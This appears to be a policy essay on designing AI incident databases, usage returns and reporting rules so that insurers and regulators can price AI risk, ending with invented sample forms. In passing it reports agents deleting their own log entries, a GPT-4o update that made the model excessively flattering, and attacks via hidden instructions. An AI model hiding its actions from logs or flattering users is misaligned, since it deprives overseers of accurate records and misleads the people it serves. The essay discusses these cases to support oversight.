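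Correcting for missing cases can change comparisons as well as totals. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) examined ALS, a fatal nerve disease, among US military personnel. The recorded rate was 1.5 times as high among those deployed to the Gulf War as among the others. After correction it was 1.7 times as high, because the lists had missed a larger share of the cases among deployed personnel. A comparison of two AI providers would be distorted in the same way if different shares of their incidents were reported. Insurers would also want to know the size of unreported losses. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses several reporting systems to estimate both the number of unreported incidents and the deaths in them. An insurer could try the same approach to estimate unreported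 financial losses.

### Categories that survive a revision

A database needs a core of facts that doesn't change, such as the dates, the system, what it did and whom it affected. Labels that require judgement, such as "fraud" or "loss of control", can go in a separate layer. Sidhu and colleagues propose machine-readable reports so that analysts can add more detailed taxonomies later. A coding manual would settle doubtful cases, and each year two coders could label the same sample and publish how often they agree.

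Incident report templates need to define even their dates. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the European Commission's template has a field for an incident's end date but doesn't specify whether that means the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. Their own template defines it as the day the system returned to normal, and reporters can mark each date as known, estimated or unknown.

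The same approach would remove the need to decide whether Anthropic's 20 visa applications were one incident or 20. If the record listed both the single fault and the 20 applications, each analyst could count whichever suited their question.

Labels will still have to change as AI changes. When a category changes, coders should label a few hundred incidents under the old and new manuals. If the old definition of fraud covers 80 of them and the new one covers 100, an analyst can divide later fraud counts by 1.25 to continue the old series. Language models could do most of the labeling cheaply, with people checking a sample.

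The reviewers of Trout and colleagues' report object that, because AI agents work in so many industries, a form detailed enough to be useful in all of them would overburden the companies that fill it in. They suggest a general form for failures specific to agents, with the details left to each industry's existing reporting system. This is a sensible compromise if the form and the industry systems use the same incident ID. Otherwise analysts would again have to match records by hand.

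### Loss amounts that follow the claim

The first estimate of a loss is often wrong. Trout and colleagues note that many lawsuits over AI settle out of court or end months or years after the incident. An incident record should therefore contain the latest estimate, the amount paid so far and whether any claim is still open, and someone should update it at least once a year until the last claim closes. Sidhu and colleagues' template has a field for economic damage, but it appears to be optional.

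Insurers are better placed than providers to supply these figures, because they have to estimate unpaid claims for their own accounts. In medicine, the Closed Claims Project pooled malpractice data on anaesthesia and used them to develop best practices. Trout and colleagues credit this work with contributing to a sharp fall in deaths. However, insurers see only insured losses that are large enough for the customer to claim.

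Loss amounts belong in a confidential part of the record, because a company facing a lawsuit won't want to write down a figure that the plaintiff can use. The form should also distinguish a loss of zero from an unknown loss. *Whose Risks Count?* had this problem with companies' securities filings. When a filing did not disclose the risk behind an incident, the researchers could not tell whether the incident had cost the company nothing or an undisclosed amount.

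### Version, safeguards and autonomy

To judge whether old incidents still matter, an actuary needs to know which version of a system failed, which safeguards were on and how much the system could do without approval. Sidhu and colleagues' template covers all of these. The usage return has to break down usage by the same categories, since calculating an incident rate for version 4.2 requires usage figures for that version.

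The model version is often the first clue to an incident's cause. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues note that the cause wasn't obvious even to OpenAI, which suspected a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. If an incident form had required a root cause within days, OpenAI would have had to guess, but it could have reported the version number immediately.

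Companies will regard much of the technical detail as a trade secret. Ezell and colleagues address this by separating what goes into the report from what developers and deployers keep for investigators, such as activity logs and system documentation. GovAI similarly wants the law to specify which data developers must preserve. It also asks for more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to its developer, which Hugging Face could not do at first.

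Storing logs costs money, and a stored log may be incomplete. Hoefer notes that the voluntary federal practices of October 2026 call for tamper-resistant logs. But Theodoro points out that this protection shows only that nobody altered the entries, not that the log contains every action. Agents have sometimes deleted their own log entries, and ordinary software faults cause other entries to go missing. Investigators should therefore also keep a record of changes in the outside system, such as payments that left a bank account.

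### Near misses without a flood of reports

GovAI recommends mandatory reporting of near misses, and of incidents during training, testing and internal use. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) also argue for stronger information-sharing requirements after the Hugging Face breach, which began in an internal test. Voluntary reporting alone would probably miss the most embarrassing cases. Trout and colleagues doubt that any amount of persuasion would get developers to share near misses that could hurt their reputation.

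A broad duty to report could overwhelm the regulator. In a hospital study cited by Wei and Heim, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. If AI incidents followed a similar pattern, a regulator that expects 100 reports of major harm a year would receive more than 10,000 reports. It would be better to require a full report on every serious incident, a quarterly count of near misses, and full reports on a random sample of those near misses. A 5% sample would add about 400 reports a year and still show which kinds of near misses are common.

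A regulator that punished high counts of near misses would give companies a reason to look for them less. Wei and Heim find a consensus in safety research that organisations shouldn't punish people for reporting their own near misses. Publishing the share of runs each company searched would help readers see why companies' counts differ.

### Safe harbours and penalties

A safe harbour protects a company from some of the consequences of what it reports. GovAI wants governments to pilot one to encourage early and candid reports. The White House task force's call for agencies to limit regulatory liability is a step towards one. An unnamed official said the task force wants the limits to last 12 months and possibly longer (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*).

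Leniency from regulators doesn't stop private lawsuits, so CSIS wants Congress to protect reports from freedom of information requests and from discovery, the process by which plaintiffs obtain documents before a trial. This protection could let careless companies escape responsibility by reporting their incidents. Aviation reporting programs address this problem by protecting the report without excusing every kind of conduct, and an AI law could do the same. It could still let plaintiffs use the underlying logs and emails, and it could remove protection from companies that report late or leave out facts.

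A temporary safe harbour would also distort the statistics. If it raised the share of incidents reported from 30% to 60% for a year and then expired, the number of reports would double and then halve, even if the amount of harm stayed the same. A permanent rule would give better data, even if the protection were weaker.

Confidentiality does not guarantee participation either. The US rail regulator copied the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), again with NASA collecting the reports, but only 23 of about 800 railroad companies joined, according to Wei and Heim. Some later left because they thought the programme was ineffective. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests a kind of bond, which developers would pay upfront and get back in instalments as long as they took part in good faith. This would give them a reason to stay, though someone would have to judge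 whether they were acting in good faith.

The law should require companies to report severe incidents and penalize those that don't, because the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to report voluntarily. It should also define precisely which incidents must be reported. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their breach notification laws, and companies then failed to report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches, according to research by Kesari that Wei and Heim cite.

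Regulators will find it easier to enforce usage returns than incident reports, because they can see when a return is missing but may never learn of an unreported incident. Fines for missing returns could start immediately, while fines for unreported incidents should apply only if the company knew about the incident or failed to carry out required searches.

### Investigation and access

Companies have an interest in how they explain their failures, so GovAI wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes reporting to an independent body and an investigative safety board. The US National Transportation Safety Board has no regulatory powers and lets outside experts and the parties take part, which Wei and Heim think has made them more willing to cooperate. Investigations are too expensive for routine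 cases, but a board could examine the largest losses and give the same cause code to every incident caused by one fault. Insurers need these shared codes to assess accumulation risk.

An investigation helps insurers only if they can see the results. A regulator could publish totals, give approved researchers individual records on a secure system, and let an insurer see an applicant's history with the applicant's consent. CSIS argues that security is less of an obstacle than in cyber reporting, because attackers learn little from the news that an AI system invented a medical code or approved a fraudulent invoice. That is true of ordinary errors but less convincing for an attack that uses hidden instructions, which others could copy. The regulator should withhold the method of such an attack until developers have fixed the weakness.

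Insurers could also share more claims data with one another. Trout and colleagues explain that US antitrust law does not prevent them from pooling it. Insurers hold back mainly because each hopes its own data will give it a pricing advantage.

### How the proposals compare

CSIS proposes a database at NIST with two tracks. Companies would report routine incidents to an anonymous, voluntary system modelled on ASRS, and a new law would require reports of severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared database from public records and their customers' data, alongside government reporting systems. The OECD's common reporting framework has 29 criteria and, according to Sidhu and colleagues, emphasises how people were using a system and how autonomous it was.

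The table shows which of the four things an actuary needs each proposal would supply:

| Proposal | Exposure | Reporting share | Severity | Stable categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI's seven recommendations | No | Would raise it, not measure it | No | No |
| CSIS's two-track database | No | Would raise it, not measure it | Intended, but no loss field specified | Partly, through a defined threshold |
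| OECD framework | No | No | Partly | Mostly |
| Template by Sidhu and colleagues | No | No | Partly, through an optional field | Mostly |
| Insurers' database proposed by Trout and colleagues | Partly, if insurers add policy counts and usage | No | Yes, for insured losses | Yes, if insurers agree on a taxonomy |

CSIS calls its database the cheapest of its reforms and expects actuaries to estimate base rates once enough incidents accumulate. Experience with the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) shows that they couldn't do so from the reports alone. A database modeled on ASRS would also need audits and filings on how much AI systems are used before it could help much with pricing.

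CSIS also points to a consensus that better incident data is needed. Insurers want it, and so do Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, two academics who doubt that insurance can regulate AI. The Brussels think tank Bruegel has proposed a public EU registry. This consensus does not necessarily extend to what the reports should contain, but the proposals fit together fairly well. A regulator could adopt the template by Sidhu and colleagues, take loss amounts from insurers and use GovAI's recommendations to widen the duty to report. Measuring what share of incidents get reported would still require a separate programme of audits or surveys.

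### A minimum record

A usable system could start with two short forms. The first describes one incident. In this invented case, an AI agent that pays invoices has fallen for forged ones:

| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Incident ID and report | 2028-0318, first update | Known |
| Occurred, discovered, first reported | 4 May, 19 May and 24 May 2028 | Known |
| System and version | Invoice agent 4.2, built on model M7 | Known |
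| Autonomy and safeguards | Pays up to 50,000 euros without approval; sender check switched off | Known |
| What happened | Paid 14 forged invoices | Known |
| Harm or near miss | Harm: financial loss for one business customer | Known |
| Shared cause | Cause 092, also behind incidents 0319 and 0325 | Estimated |
| Loss and claim | 265,000 euros after recoveries; claim open | Estimated |
| Coding manual | Version 1.1 | Known |

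The second form is the provider's usage return for the same quarter. A provider with no incidents would file it with zeros:

| Invoice agent, April to June 2028 | Version 4.1 | Version 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Business customers | 900 | 300 |
| Tasks completed | 8 million | 2 million |
| Tasks completed without human approval | 2 million | 1.2 million |
| Share of runs searched for incidents | 10% | 10% |
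| Incidents this quarter, known so far | 2 | 3 |
| Incidents from earlier quarters, discovered in this one | 1 | 0 |
| Near misses | 40 | 35 |

Version 4.2 had 2.5 incidents per million tasks completed without approval, and version 4.1 had 1.0. Across all tasks, the rates were 1.5 and 0.25. This sixfold difference overstates the gap because version 4.2 completed a much larger share of its tasks without approval. All three of version 4.2's incidents also seem to come from one fault, so they are weak evidence that it fails more often in general. An insurer that covered all three customers would still have three claims to pay.
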